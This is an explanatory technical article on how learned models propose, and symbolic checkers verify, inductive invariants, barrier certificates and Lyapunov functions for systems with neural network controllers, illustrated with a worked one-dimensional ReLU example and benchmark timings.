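# Learned models that propose invariants and lemmas for the formal verification of neural controllers

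## Why does proving a neural controller safe require an intermediate claim?

A neural controller is a trained neural network that maps the observed state of a system to a control action. For example, it might take the distance and speed of the car ahead and output an acceleration. Engineers like such controllers because training can balance goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as passenger comfort and energy use. But nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do in every state it may encounter. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that covers all of those states, whereas testing covers only the ones somebody tried.

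Proofs that a system with a neural controller is safe or stable nearly always use an intermediate claim, a set or function whose existence implies the result. Finding this claim is usually the hard part, and a growing line of research uses learned models to do it. A neural network or language model (the *proposer*) suggests a claim, and a symbolic tool (the *checker*) accepts it only with a proof. Much of the underlying theory is older and concerns systems without neural networks, so the definitions below also apply to a *symbolic controller*, which is an explicit formula.

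### The closed loop

A controller and the system it controls form a *closed loop*. In discrete time, the loop is described by x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), where x is the current state, π the controller, f the dynamics and x⁺ the next state. In continuous time, it is described by the differential equation ẋ = f(x, π(x)). Each action changes the next state that the controller sees. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) therefore argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that checking a network's input-output behaviour by itself cannot establish safety, because it leaves out the physics that turn outputs into new inputs.

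A safety problem adds two sets of states, the *initial set*, where the system may start, and the *unsafe set*, which it must never enter. The closed loop is *safe* if no trajectory from the initial set ever reaches the unsafe set. *Stability* means that trajectories starting close to a target state stay close to it, and the stronger *asymptotic stability* means that they also converge to it. Neither safety nor stability implies the other. For example, a drone can settle at its hover height but hit a wall on the way there.

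A one-dimensional example, small enough to work through by hand, shows most of what follows. The state is a single number x. Without control it grows by a fifth at every step, and the controller adds a push u to bring it back towards zero:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = 1 − ReLU(0.8x + 1) + ReLU(0.8x − 1)

ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0, is a standard building block of neural networks, so this controller is a neural network with two hidden neurons. Its output is −0.8x clipped to the range from −1 to 1. When |x| ≤ 1.25, the next state is 0.4x, which is much closer to zero. When |x| is larger, the output is at its limit, so the next state is 1.2x − 1 for positive x and 1.2x + 1 for negative x. The initial set is |x| ≤ 2 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 6.

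This loop is safe. From the worst starting point, 2, the state moves through 1.4, 0.68 and 0.272 towards zero. But because the push is limited, it only just cancels the growth at x = 5, and beyond 5 the growth is larger. For example, a state of 5.9 is outside the unsafe set, but the next state is 6.08, which is inside it.

### Why a longer simulation does not settle it

Simulation covers finitely many starting points for finitely many steps, and a failure can take many steps to appear. In the example, the distance from 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. A state that starts at 5.001 reaches about 5.24 after 30 steps and crosses 6 only at step 38. If the initial set had included 5.001, an engineer who simulated 30 steps would have seen nothing wrong.

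Reachability analysis removes the dependence on chosen starting points. It computes a set that contains every state the system can be in at each step up to some horizon, but it guarantees nothing beyond that horizon. Teuber and colleagues note that such guarantees tend to span seconds rather than minutes or hours, whereas a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

Computing more steps is not enough to prove safety, because the computed sets are over-approximations and their errors compound from step to step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, gives this as the reason closed-loop verifiers have finite horizons. The same effect appears in the example. Suppose a tool tracks only the ranges of x and u, and not the fact that u is negative when x is positive. From |x| ≤ 2 it computes |x⁺| ≤ 1.2 × 2 + 1 = 3.4. The next two bounds are 5.08 and 7.096, so after three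 steps the tool can no longer rule out a crash, even though the true bound is then 0.272.

Better tools track such correlations. *Closing the Loop* (2026) contrasts a loose "concrete" mode, which discards them at each step, with a tighter "symbolic" mode, which carries them across the whole horizon. Some of its runs on neural-controller benchmarks from the ARCH-COMP 2025 competition are still inconclusive, because of an error or too much imprecision. The analysis covers only a bounded horizon, even when a run is conclusive.

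Reachability analysis can occasionally give a guarantee that holds for all time, not just for the steps it computes. The exact one-step set from |x| ≤ 2 is |x| ≤ 1.4, which lies inside the original set, so no trajectory that starts in |x| ≤ 2 can ever leave it. The guarantee has no time limit because the analysis has found an invariant set.

### Inductive invariants and lemmas

An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step of the closed loop can leave. If it also contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for all time. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use three conditions for loops with a neural controller:

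- every initial state lies in the set;
- if a state lies in the set, so does every successor of it;
- every state in the set is safe.

The argument is ordinary mathematical induction. The state at time 0 is in the set, and if the state at time t is in the set, so is the state at time t + 1. Proving the second claim requires checking only a single step from an arbitrary state in the set, and the conclusion covers runs of any length.

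The safety property itself, |x| < 6, is true of every state that the example can reach from its initial set, but it is not inductive, because 5.9 satisfies it and steps to 6.08, which does not. The loop never reaches 5.9, but a one-step argument can't use that fact, because it can assume only that the current state satisfies the claim. The proof therefore needs a stronger claim that excludes 5.9. The claim |x| ≤ 5.5 excludes it but still fails, since 5.5 steps to 5.6. The claim |x| ≤ 4 works. It contains the initial set and implies |x| < 6, and because a larger x always has a larger successor, the largest successor is that of 4, which is 3.8.

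A safety proof generally needs an intermediate claim because the safety property is usually too weak: knowing that it holds at one step is not enough to prove that it holds at the next. The property has to be strengthened, and how to do so can't be read off from its statement.

A set like |x| ≤ 4 serves as a *lemma*, an intermediate statement that is proved first and then used to prove the main property. Lemmas can also be more local. Zhou and Tripakis split the inductiveness condition in two using a statement they call a bridge. One proof shows that the network satisfies the bridge, and a second proof uses the bridge in place of the network. In the running example, a suitable bridge is that u = −1 whenever 1.25 ≤ x ≤ 4, u = 1 whenever −4 ≤ x ≤ −1.25, and |u| ≤ 1 in between. A few lines of arithmetic, with no reference to the ReLUs, then show that no successor of |x| ≤ 4 exceeds 3.8 in absolute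 value. The cruder lemma "|u| ≤ 1 everywhere" is true but too weak, because it allows a step from 4 to 5.8. Zhou and Tripakis also show, using a counter that runs from 0 to 3, that a lemma about the network's outputs alone can be too weak and may have to specify which outputs go with which inputs.

Their algorithm finds bridges by itself. It takes the candidate invariant as given, however, so somebody or something still has to supply that.

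### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Describing the invariant by a function is often more convenient than listing the set. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) brought the *barrier certificate* to safety verification. This is a function B with B(x) ≤ 0 on all initial states and B(x) > 0 on all unsafe states, plus a condition that prevents trajectories from crossing from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. The states with B ≤ 0 serve as the invariant, and *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) accordingly describes a barrier certificate as a "functional inductive invariant". Prajna and Jadbabaie's systems had no neural controllers, but the definition does not depend on how f arises.

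In continuous time the third condition reads

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. A trajectory cannot go from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, because B would have to increase through zero, and B is always decreasing when it equals zero.

The strict inequality matters for soundness. Prajna and Jadbabaie's original theorem uses ≤ instead, and *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, by Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues, points out that this version is unsound in degenerate cases and that a later overview article repeated it. For example, suppose ẋ = 1, the system starts from x ≤ −1, and x ≥ 1 is unsafe. The function B(x) = x³ is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set, and its rate of change, 3x², is 0 where B = 0. All three conditions hold with ≤, yet the system moves from −1 into the unsafe set.

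For discrete time, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, a benchmark of systems with no neural controllers, use the condition

B(x⁺) ≤ B(x) for every x in the state space.

If B starts at or below zero and never increases, it never becomes positive, so the condition implies safety. The condition is stronger than necessary, though, because inductiveness requires only that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(x⁺) ≤ 0 and does not constrain states where B is positive.

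The running example shows the difference between the two conditions. Let B(x) = |x| − 4, so that B ≤ 0 is the invariant |x| ≤ 4 from before. The "never increases" condition fails for every |x| > 5. For example, at 5.5, B rises from 1.5 to 1.6. The loop cannot reach these states, so they don't affect safety, but a checker using the stronger condition would still reject this B. The flattened function B(x) = min(|x|, 5) − 4 describes the same invariant and never increases anywhere. No polynomial in x can prove safety under the stronger condition if that condition must hold on the whole real line. A nonconstant polynomial that is positive for all x ≥ 6 tends to infinity as x grows. The trajectory from 6 also tends to infinity, so the polynomial must increase along it at some point. A constant polynomial fails too, because it cannot be both ≤ 0 on the initial set and > 0 on the unsafe set. The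 choice of condition therefore determines which kinds of function can prove the property.

Prajna and Jadbabaie explain that the stronger condition makes certificates easier to find. Certificates that never increase form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two valid ones is also valid, and convex optimisation can search such a set efficiently. The weaker condition loses this convexity, so their paper uses an iterative search, for which a certificate that meets the stronger condition is a useful starting point.

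Several compromises are in use. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires B(x⁺) ≤ λB(x) for a constant λ between 0 and 1, and only on states outside the unsafe set. Where B is negative, this lets it rise towards zero but not past it. The function |x| − 4 still fails, because at x = 5.9 it goes from 1.9 to 2.08, which no λ ≤ 1 permits. *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) calls the "never increases" condition often too strict to satisfy and uses *k-inductive* certificates instead. In the version in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026), B may rise by as much as ε in one step, provided that after k steps it is no higher than it was. Unsafe states must then have B > (k − 1)ε, to leave room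 for the temporary rise. That paper also drops the demands on states where B is above a threshold, which brings the condition back towards plain inductiveness. The conditions for a valid barrier certificate therefore differ between papers.

For stability, the corresponding object is a *Lyapunov function*: a continuous function V with V = 0 at the target state, V > 0 everywhere else in the region of interest, and V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) along trajectories (in continuous time, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0). Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, suggests thinking of V as stored energy. A system that starts with little energy and never gains any stays near the target, and if it loses energy everywhere except at the target, it converges there. In the running example, V(x) = |x| works on |x| ≤ 4, where every nonzero state has a successor strictly closer to zero.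 It fails on the whole line, as it should, because a state of 5.5 never returns to the target. A stability proof of this kind therefore applies to a particular region, which the loop must be unable to leave.

Barrier certificates, Lyapunov functions and a few related functions are called *certificates*. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) treats them as one family of functions that a neural network can represent. With a neural network, nobody has to choose the function's building blocks by hand or restrict the dynamics to polynomials.

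### Proposing and checking

No algorithm can correctly decide safety for every closed-loop system. Asarin and Maler, cited by Taheri and colleagues, showed that the problem is undecidable even for some systems with piecewise-constant dynamics. Checking a proposed invariant can be easier. Sogokon and colleagues report that, for polynomial differential equations and sets described by polynomial inequalities, it is decidable whether a given set is invariant, but searching for an invariant one with the same methods is impractical. It is therefore reasonable to guess an invariant by any method, as long as the check is rigorous.

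The usual method is a loop called *counterexample-guided synthesis* (CEGIS), which Lv and colleagues describe as alternating between learning a candidate and validating it. Here is how it could work on the running example.

1. An engineer fixes the dynamics, the controller, the initial and unsafe sets, and the *proof obligations*, the conditions that any candidate must meet.
2. The proposer suggests a candidate, say |x| ≤ 5.5.
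3. The checker negates each obligation and searches for a state that satisfies the negation. No initial state lies outside |x| ≤ 5.5, and no unsafe state lies inside it. But x = 5.5 is in the set and its successor, 5.6, is not.
4. The checker returns 5.5 as a *counterexample*, and the proposer uses it to form another candidate, say |x| ≤ 4.
5. The checker searches again and this time proves that no violating state exists. The candidate is now an inductive invariant, and the loop stops.

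The checker is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. Scaling it to networks of realistic size is a separate problem. Step 4 involves a choice. The transition from 5.5 to 5.6 shows that the candidate is wrong, but not whether to shrink the set to exclude 5.5 or enlarge it to include 5.6. Enlarging it won't work here because the same trajectory continues through 5.72 and 5.864 to 6.04, but one counterexample doesn't reveal that. A proposer that captures some of the dynamics can save many rounds.

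A learned model need not propose a complete candidate. It can propose a *template*, which fixes the candidate's form but leaves its coefficients open, such as |x| ≤ c, or B(x) = c₁b₁(x) + … + cₙbₙ(x) with fixed terms bᵢ and unknown numbers cᵢ. A solver or optimiser then looks for values that meet the obligations. Prajna and Jadbabaie had already used this approach, with people choosing the terms.

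Later researchers also found that computed certificates need checking. Sum-of-squares optimisation is the standard technique for polynomial templates, but Sogokon and colleagues warn that numerical inaccuracies make most of the certificates it produces subtly incorrect. In one of their own examples, they adjusted the coefficients by hand to get a true certificate. Panja and Platzer (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, likewise say that such a certificate needs an independent check after synthesis, and they propose a way to compute a proof of validity along with it. Networks trained to act as barrier functions can also be wrong, because they are trained only on samples. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, observe that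 these methods generally do not guarantee a true barrier function, so they build a separate certification step.

An unreliable proposer is tolerable because a separate checker tests each candidate against the obligations, regardless of where the candidate came from. A language model that hallucinates half of its suggestions wastes solver time and may never produce a good one, but it cannot turn a false claim into a proved one. This guarantee requires a sound checker and obligations that imply the property. The published obligations in the x³ example did not imply it, so even a correct checker would have approved a system that crashes. The proof also applies to the physical system only as far as the equations for f describe that system.

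Failing to find a certificate is much less informative than finding one. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, note that when a search for a barrier certificate fails, it remains unclear whether no certificate exists or the method missed it. In the running example, a proposer that is limited to polynomials and must meet the "never increases" condition on the whole line would never find a certificate, even though the loop is safe.

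## How is a proposed claim checked when the controller is a neural network?

Every proof obligation for an invariant or a certificate has the form "for all states, if P holds then Q holds". For the invariant |x| ≤ 4 of the running example, P is |x| ≤ 4 and Q is |x⁺| ≤ 4. As in the CEGIS loop, the checker negates the obligation and searches for a single state where P holds and Q does not. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) explains that solvers struggle with large formulas that begin with "for all", but in practice can often decide whether one violating state exists. A Lyapunov candidate can fail because V is not positive somewhere or because V does not decrease somewhere, and the paper's checker sends the solver a separate, smaller query for each. The systems in the paper had no neural controller, but checkers for neural controllers also negate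 the obligation and search for a violating state.

The search can end in four ways:

- *unsat*: no state satisfies P without Q, so the obligation holds;
- *sat*: the solver has found a state that breaks the obligation. This refutes the candidate but not the safety of the system, as 5.5 did for |x| ≤ 5.5;
- *δ-sat*: some state satisfies a slightly weakened version of the query, which neither proves nor refutes the obligation;
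- *timeout*: the solver ran out of time, which establishes nothing.

A solver can answer δ-sat even when a proposed invariant holds, so that answer alone does not establish a counterexample. For instance, the set |x| ≤ 5 is also an inductive invariant of the running example, because 5 steps exactly to 5. If the solver relaxes both inequalities in the query by δ, it looks for a state with |x| ≤ 5 + δ and |x⁺| > 5 − δ. The state x = 5 satisfies both however small δ is, so the solver answers δ-sat. It gives the same answer for |x| ≤ 5.5, which is not an invariant. The set |x| ≤ 4 is easier to prove invariant because its successors stay within 3.8. With this margin of 0.2, even the relaxed query is unsatisfiable for every δ below 0.09.

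### Case splits on ReLUs

A ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs 0. Once a solver fixes this choice for every neuron, the network becomes a linear function. The running example has two neurons, ReLU(0.8x + 1) and ReLU(0.8x − 1), so there are four cases:

- both on, which requires x ≥ 1.25 and gives x⁺ = 1.2x − 1;
- only ReLU(0.8x + 1) on, which requires |x| ≤ 1.25 and gives x⁺ = 0.4x;
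- both off, which requires x ≤ −1.25 and gives x⁺ = 1.2x + 1;
- only ReLU(0.8x − 1) on, which is impossible, because x would have to be at most −1.25 and at least 1.25.

With both neurons on, x⁺ > 4 requires x > 4.1, and x⁺ < −4 requires x < −2.5. Neither is compatible with 1.25 ≤ x ≤ 4. The remaining cases lead to contradictions in the same way, so the solver returns unsat, which proves the obligation.

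A network with m neurons has up to 2^m cases. Most are usually impossible, but the number that remain depends heavily on the dimension of the state. A single hidden layer of 32 neurons can divide a two-dimensional state space into up to 529 regions and a six-dimensional one into up to 1.1 million. If the certificate is also a neural network, its neurons are added to the controller's, and in discrete time they are added twice because the obligation contains both B(x) and B(x⁺).

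Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, found a way to skip most of the regions. Their certificates are ReLU networks, for continuous-time systems with no neural controller. Such a B is linear on each region. They prove that the set B ≤ 0 is invariant if and only if, on every region that the boundary runs through,

w · f(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0,

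where w is the slope of B on that region. Regions away from the boundary don't matter. The non-strict ≤ was unsound in the earlier example with B(x) = x³, because the slope of x³ vanishes exactly where B = 0. It is harmless here because Ren and colleagues assume that B is never zero across a whole region, so each linear piece along the boundary has a nonzero slope.

The algorithm picks one point on each side of the boundary and keeps halving the segment between them until it finds a region on the boundary. It then crosses shared faces to neighbouring boundary regions, which reaches all of them if the boundary is connected. On each region, an optimiser searches for a state with w · f(x) > 0, which would refute the candidate. If the dynamics are linear, finding no such state proves the obligation. With nonlinear dynamics, the optimiser may have stopped at a local optimum, so an SMT solver has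 to confirm the result.

The dynamics f determine whether that solver can settle the question. If f is polynomial, Z3, a widely used SMT solver, can in principle answer sat or unsat exactly. If f contains sines or exponentials, as the equations for a pendulum or a drone do, Ren and colleagues use dReal, which computes with intervals. It discards boxes of states where a violation is impossible and divides the rest until they are smaller than its precision. An unsat answer from dReal is a proof. Its only other answer is δ-sat, which means that a violation exists once the constraints are loosened by a small tolerance δ, so the violation may not be real. An engineer can check by evaluating the original obligation at the point dReal returns. If the obligation fails there by more than rounding error, the counterexample is real.

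### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs from bounds on its inputs, layer by layer, without reasoning exactly about each neuron. The simplest version uses plain intervals. If |x| ≤ 4, then 0.8x + 1 lies in [−2.2, 4.2] and its ReLU in [0, 4.2], while 0.8x − 1 lies in [−4.2, 2.2] and its ReLU in [0, 2.2]. The control u = 1 − ReLU(0.8x + 1) + ReLU(0.8x − 1) therefore lies in [−3.2, 3.2]. Adding 1.2x, which lies in [−4.8, 4.8], puts x⁺ in [−8, 8]. This interval is too wide to prove the claim that x⁺ lies in [−4, 4].

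Plain interval arithmetic still fails when the range is split at ±1.25 so that no neuron switches within a piece. On [1.25, 4], ReLU(0.8x + 1) lies in [2, 4.2] and ReLU(0.8x − 1) in [0, 2.2], so intervals give u in [−3.2, 1.2] and x⁺ in [−1.7, 6]. But the two ReLUs differ by exactly 2 on this piece, so u is always −1. Interval arithmetic tracks each neuron's range but not the relation between neurons, so it allows for an impossible state where ReLU(0.8x + 1) is 2 and ReLU(0.8x − 1) is 2.2.

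Linear bounds keep the link by expressing every neuron in terms of x. On [1.25, 4] the neurons are 0.8x + 1 and 0.8x − 1. The x terms cancel in u, so x⁺ = 1.2x − 1, which lies in [0.5, 3.8]. The other two pieces give [−0.5, 0.5] and [−3.8, −0.5]. All three ranges lie inside [−4, 4], which proves the claim. Plain intervals would also prove it, but only after cutting [1.25, 4] into at least four smaller pieces.

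If a neuron is on for some inputs in a piece and off for others, the method encloses its output between two lines. For an input y between a < 0 and b > 0, ReLU(y) lies below the line that joins (a, 0) to (b, b) and above the line αy, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The choice of slope can decide whether the proof succeeds. On the whole range |x| ≤ 4, the upper bound on x⁺ is 8 − 4.2α, where α is the slope for ReLU(0.8x + 1). A slope of 0 gives 8, no better than plain intervals, but a slope of 1 gives 3.8. For the lower bound, a slope of 0 for ReLU(0.8x − 1) gives −3.8. Linear bounds with well-chosen slopes can therefore prove this claim without splitting the range.

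The tool α,β-CROWN applies the method to much larger problems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for control. The user writes the controller, the dynamics and the certificate as one graph of elementary operations, such as additions, products, ReLUs and sines. Working backwards from the output, the tool replaces each operation with linear bounds until the bounds on the output depend only on the state. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

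If the resulting bound is too loose, the tool uses *branch and bound*: it divides the box of states in two and repeats the calculation on each half. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, partly because fewer neurons can switch on or off inside them. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, but halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2^n smaller ones, so the amount of computation can still grow exponentially with dimension. Before computing any bounds, the tool runs a quick gradient-based search for a counterexample, because finding one makes the rest of the work unnecessary.

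α,β-CROWN only accepts boxes as domains, whereas the invariant in a stability proof is usually a curved set such as V(x) < ρ. Checking that V decreases on the whole surrounding box would often reject a valid V. Li and colleagues instead check, for every x in the box, that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V decreases enough and x⁺ is still in the box.

The tool can discard a small box once the computed bounds prove that one of the two alternatives holds everywhere in it. The condition on x⁺ is necessary because the tool has verified nothing outside the full box. Without that condition, the system could jump in one step to a distant state where V is low, and nothing verified would limit where it went next.

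### How a passed check can mislead

Rounding is one source of error, because the theorems behind bound propagation concern real numbers and a GPU computes with rounded ones. This hardly matters for |x| ≤ 4, where the margin is 0.2, but it can matter for |x| ≤ 5, which has no margin. If the growth factor in the running example were 1.2 + 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 1.2, the state 5 would step outside the set, but double-precision arithmetic stores both factors as the same number.

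A checker can also accept a false claim if it uses an approximation without an error bound. Engineers often replace a nonlinear function with the first terms of its Taylor series, such as sin x with x. Suppose an obligation requires sin x ≥ x − 0.01 for x between 0 and 0.5. The replacement turns this into x ≥ x − 0.01, which is true, but the original is false because sin 0.5 is about 0.479, less than the required 0.49. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) also uses first-order Taylor expansions, but adds a certified bound on the remainder. For sin x on this interval, the standard bound is about 0.06, far more than the allowed 0.01, so a checker that includes it would not accept the claim.

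Stability is also hard to prove near the target state, because V and its rate of change are both zero at the target and the decrease nearby is too small for approximate methods to confirm. A common solution is to leave out a small region around the target. In continuous time, Li and colleagues check the decrease only where V lies between two levels c₁ < c₂, and also check that no trajectory can leave through the sides of the box. This proves that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there, but not that it converges to the target.

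A proof that leaves out a small region around 0 can miss that the loop settles at a point other than 0. Suppose the network in the running example has a slight offset, so that near zero it outputs u = −0.8x + 0.003. The next state is then 0.4x + 0.003, and the loop settles at 0.005. A check of V(x) = |x| that leaves out |x| ≤ 0.01 still passes, because V decreases everywhere else. The loop is not asymptotically stable at 0, although an error of 0.005 is fine for many purposes.

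A numerical tolerance has the same effect. In one code example, Li and colleagues ask the tool to verify V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶. As long as the loop stays in the box, this condition guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it falls further. In 2020, Abate and colleagues avoided the problem by using networks with polynomial activations and an exact solver, which let them prove full asymptotic stability. Earlier counterexample-guided work on neural Lyapunov functions had excluded a neighbourhood of the target from the proof.

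### Sums of squares

Sum-of-squares methods prove that a polynomial is nonnegative by rewriting it in a form that makes this obvious. On 1.25 ≤ x ≤ 4, for example, the next state is 1.2x − 1, and

4 − (1.2x − 1) = 0.2 + 1.2(4 − x).

Neither term on the right can be negative when x ≤ 4, so x⁺ ≤ 4. In larger problems, polynomials that are sums of squares replace the constants 0.2 and 1.2. An optimiser finds these polynomials by searching for matrices with no negative eigenvalues, which is why such conditions are also called *matrix inequalities*.

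Sum-of-squares methods accept only polynomials. A ReLU neuron z = ReLU(y) can be encoded exactly by the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0, but each neuron adds a variable. A sine or a tanh neuron first needs polynomial bounds. For a polynomial of degree 4 in six state variables, the Gram matrix has 28 rows. Adding 24 variables for the neurons of a small network increases this to 496. Li and colleagues therefore describe sum-of-squares methods as limited to problems with special structure.

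Rounding in the optimiser can produce the subtly incorrect certificates that Sogokon and colleagues warned about. For the set |x| ≤ 5, the identity is 5 − (1.2x − 1) = 0 + 1.2(5 − x), and an optimiser may well return −10⁻⁹ in place of the 0, a negative term that invalidates the proof. One remedy is to round the coefficients to exact fractions and recheck the identity in exact arithmetic, though this needs some slack to absorb the change. A failed search doesn't refute the claim, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

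### The kernel of a proof assistant

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts only a complete formal proof. A small program inside it, the *kernel*, checks every step against fixed logical rules, so any tool can write the proof, even an unreliable one. The kernel can easily check the identity for |x| ≤ 4, because this only requires multiplying out both sides in exact fractions. Some systems based on language models use Lean alongside an SMT solver.

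The kernel does no searching, so checking time depends mainly on the length of the proof. Proofs about neural networks can be too long to check in practice. If a branch-and-bound run needed three million boxes, a formal version would contain millions of inequalities for the kernel to check. Users can shorten the proof by accepting an external solver's unsat answer as an axiom, but then the theorem is only as reliable as that solver.

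Even if a small kernel has checked it, a proof about a network with exact fractional weights does not automatically cover the floating-point program that runs on the vehicle.

### How large a certificate can checkers handle?

Ren and colleagues report times for 24 certificates on systems with two to six dimensions. The table shows a small and a large network for each system.

| System | Neurons in each hidden layer | Time |
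|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, nonlinear | 32 | 3.9 seconds |
| 2 dimensions, nonlinear | 96, 96 | 13 minutes |
| 3 dimensions, nonlinear | 32 | 5.3 seconds |
| 3 dimensions, nonlinear | 96, 96 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 dimensions, linear | 32 | 88 seconds |
| 4 dimensions, linear | 24, 24 | 6.3 hours |
| 6 dimensions, nonlinear | 8, 8 | 5.8 minutes |
| 6 dimensions, nonlinear | 12, 12 | 8.6 hours |

In six dimensions, going from 16 neurons to 24 made the check about 90 times slower, and both networks are very small by machine learning standards. Still, the method settled all 24 cases. The earlier exact method that Ren and colleagues used for comparison verified only five, all in two dimensions, and was inconclusive or ran out of memory on the rest.

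Vertovec and colleagues give up exactness and get much further with network size. They check *control barrier functions*, which are barrier certificates for systems whose control input is still open. For ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the obligation is that in every state with B(x) ≤ 0 some permitted input u satisfies

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −B(x).

B may then rise towards zero, but more and more slowly as it approaches. To check this, the method needs linear bounds on the network's gradient as well as its value.

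Linear bounds were faster than dReal on the same tanh networks. On two benchmarks whose networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, linear bounds took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. Linear bounds took 25 seconds on a third network of this size and 145 seconds on one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. dReal timed out on both. All of this ran on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card.

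Network size is a poor predictor of how hard a certificate is to check, though. The slowest benchmark took 36 minutes and three million regions, although its network also had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Vertovec and colleagues observe that most of the splitting happens where B or the invariance condition is close to zero. A certificate that meets its obligations with a wide margin is therefore faster to check, and some training methods are designed to produce such margins.

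None of these times includes verifying a neural controller. Ren and colleagues take f as given. Vertovec and colleagues prove that a safe input exists in each state, not that a particular controller chooses it, and four of their six benchmarks have no control input at all. If a particular neural controller were being verified, the invariance obligation would include its neurons as well as the certificate's. The systems are also small, with at most four dimensions in the linear-bound experiments.

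### Checking while the system runs

If checking a certificate over the whole state space takes too much computation, a monitor can check it during operation, only around the states that the system is about to visit. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) motivates this by comparing the number of grid points needed. If a given precision requires 100 points along each axis, covering a six-dimensional state space takes 10¹² points, while covering a single path about as long as one axis takes about 100.

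Their monitor treats the controller, neural or not, as a black box and uses only the dynamics and known limits on the control inputs. At each step it computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon. If this region touches the unsafe set, the monitor finds the boundary B = 0 between the current state and the unsafe one and checks the linear pieces of B around that boundary. A violation triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

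The warning must come early enough for the fail-safe to act. If the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds to act, each check must finish within ε seconds and look 2ε + h seconds ahead. The 2ε is needed because one ε passes during the calculation and another passes before the next result is ready.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a model of one satellite approaching another, with a six-dimensional state, ReLU barrier functions and a control step of 0.1 seconds. For a barrier function with eight layers of 16 neurons, a full check had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 200 steps ahead.

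A positive result from the monitor covers only one trajectory for the next few seconds, whereas a full proof covers every trajectory from the initial set for all time. For example, a full check had refuted a barrier function with 16 layers of 16 neurons in six seconds, but the monitor raised a warning in only 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead, and in 181 when it looked 200 steps ahead. A warning doesn't prove that the run would have gone wrong, because the predicted region also contains states that the system might never reach. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may act too late if the system is already close to leaving the invariant set. The fail-safe needs its own safety proof, because the system depends on it once the monitor raises a warning.

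## How do neural networks propose certificates for neural controllers?

In much of the research on neural controllers, a second neural network proposes the certificate. It takes a state as input and outputs the value of B or V there. Nobody knows the right values in advance, so this network is trained to satisfy the proof obligations. A program samples states, measures how badly the network violates each obligation at those states, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total violation.

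### From obligations to a loss

For a barrier certificate in discrete time, a typical loss is the sum of three averages:

- over sampled initial states, max(0, B(x) + m);
- over sampled unsafe states, max(0, m − B(x));
- over sampled states with B(x) ≤ 0, max(0, B(x⁺) + m).

Each average is zero when every sample meets its condition by at least the margin m ≥ 0, and otherwise grows with the size of the violations, so gradient descent can reduce it.

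Suppose the candidate for the running example is B(x) = |x| − c. This is a neural network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and c is its only trainable weight. The samples are the whole numbers from −7 to 7, the margin is 0, and training starts at c = 5.5. The loss is already zero, because no initial sample lies outside the set |x| ≤ 5.5, no unsafe sample lies inside it, and the largest samples inside it, 5 and −5, step to themselves. But the set is not invariant, because 5.5, which is not a sample, steps to 5.6.

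In the CEGIS loop, the checker finds the counterexample 5.5, the program adds it to the samples, and training resumes. The third average now includes 5.6 − c, and gradient descent reduces it by raising c to 5.6. But the trajectory from 5.5 keeps moving outwards, so each new counterexample raises c again, until the next state is unsafe. From then on, training can only reduce one violation by increasing another, although c = 4 would satisfy every condition. The gradient measures how B(x⁺) changes with c, but it doesn't capture that a smaller c would remove the counterexample from the set. So training can fail even when the network can represent a valid certificate.

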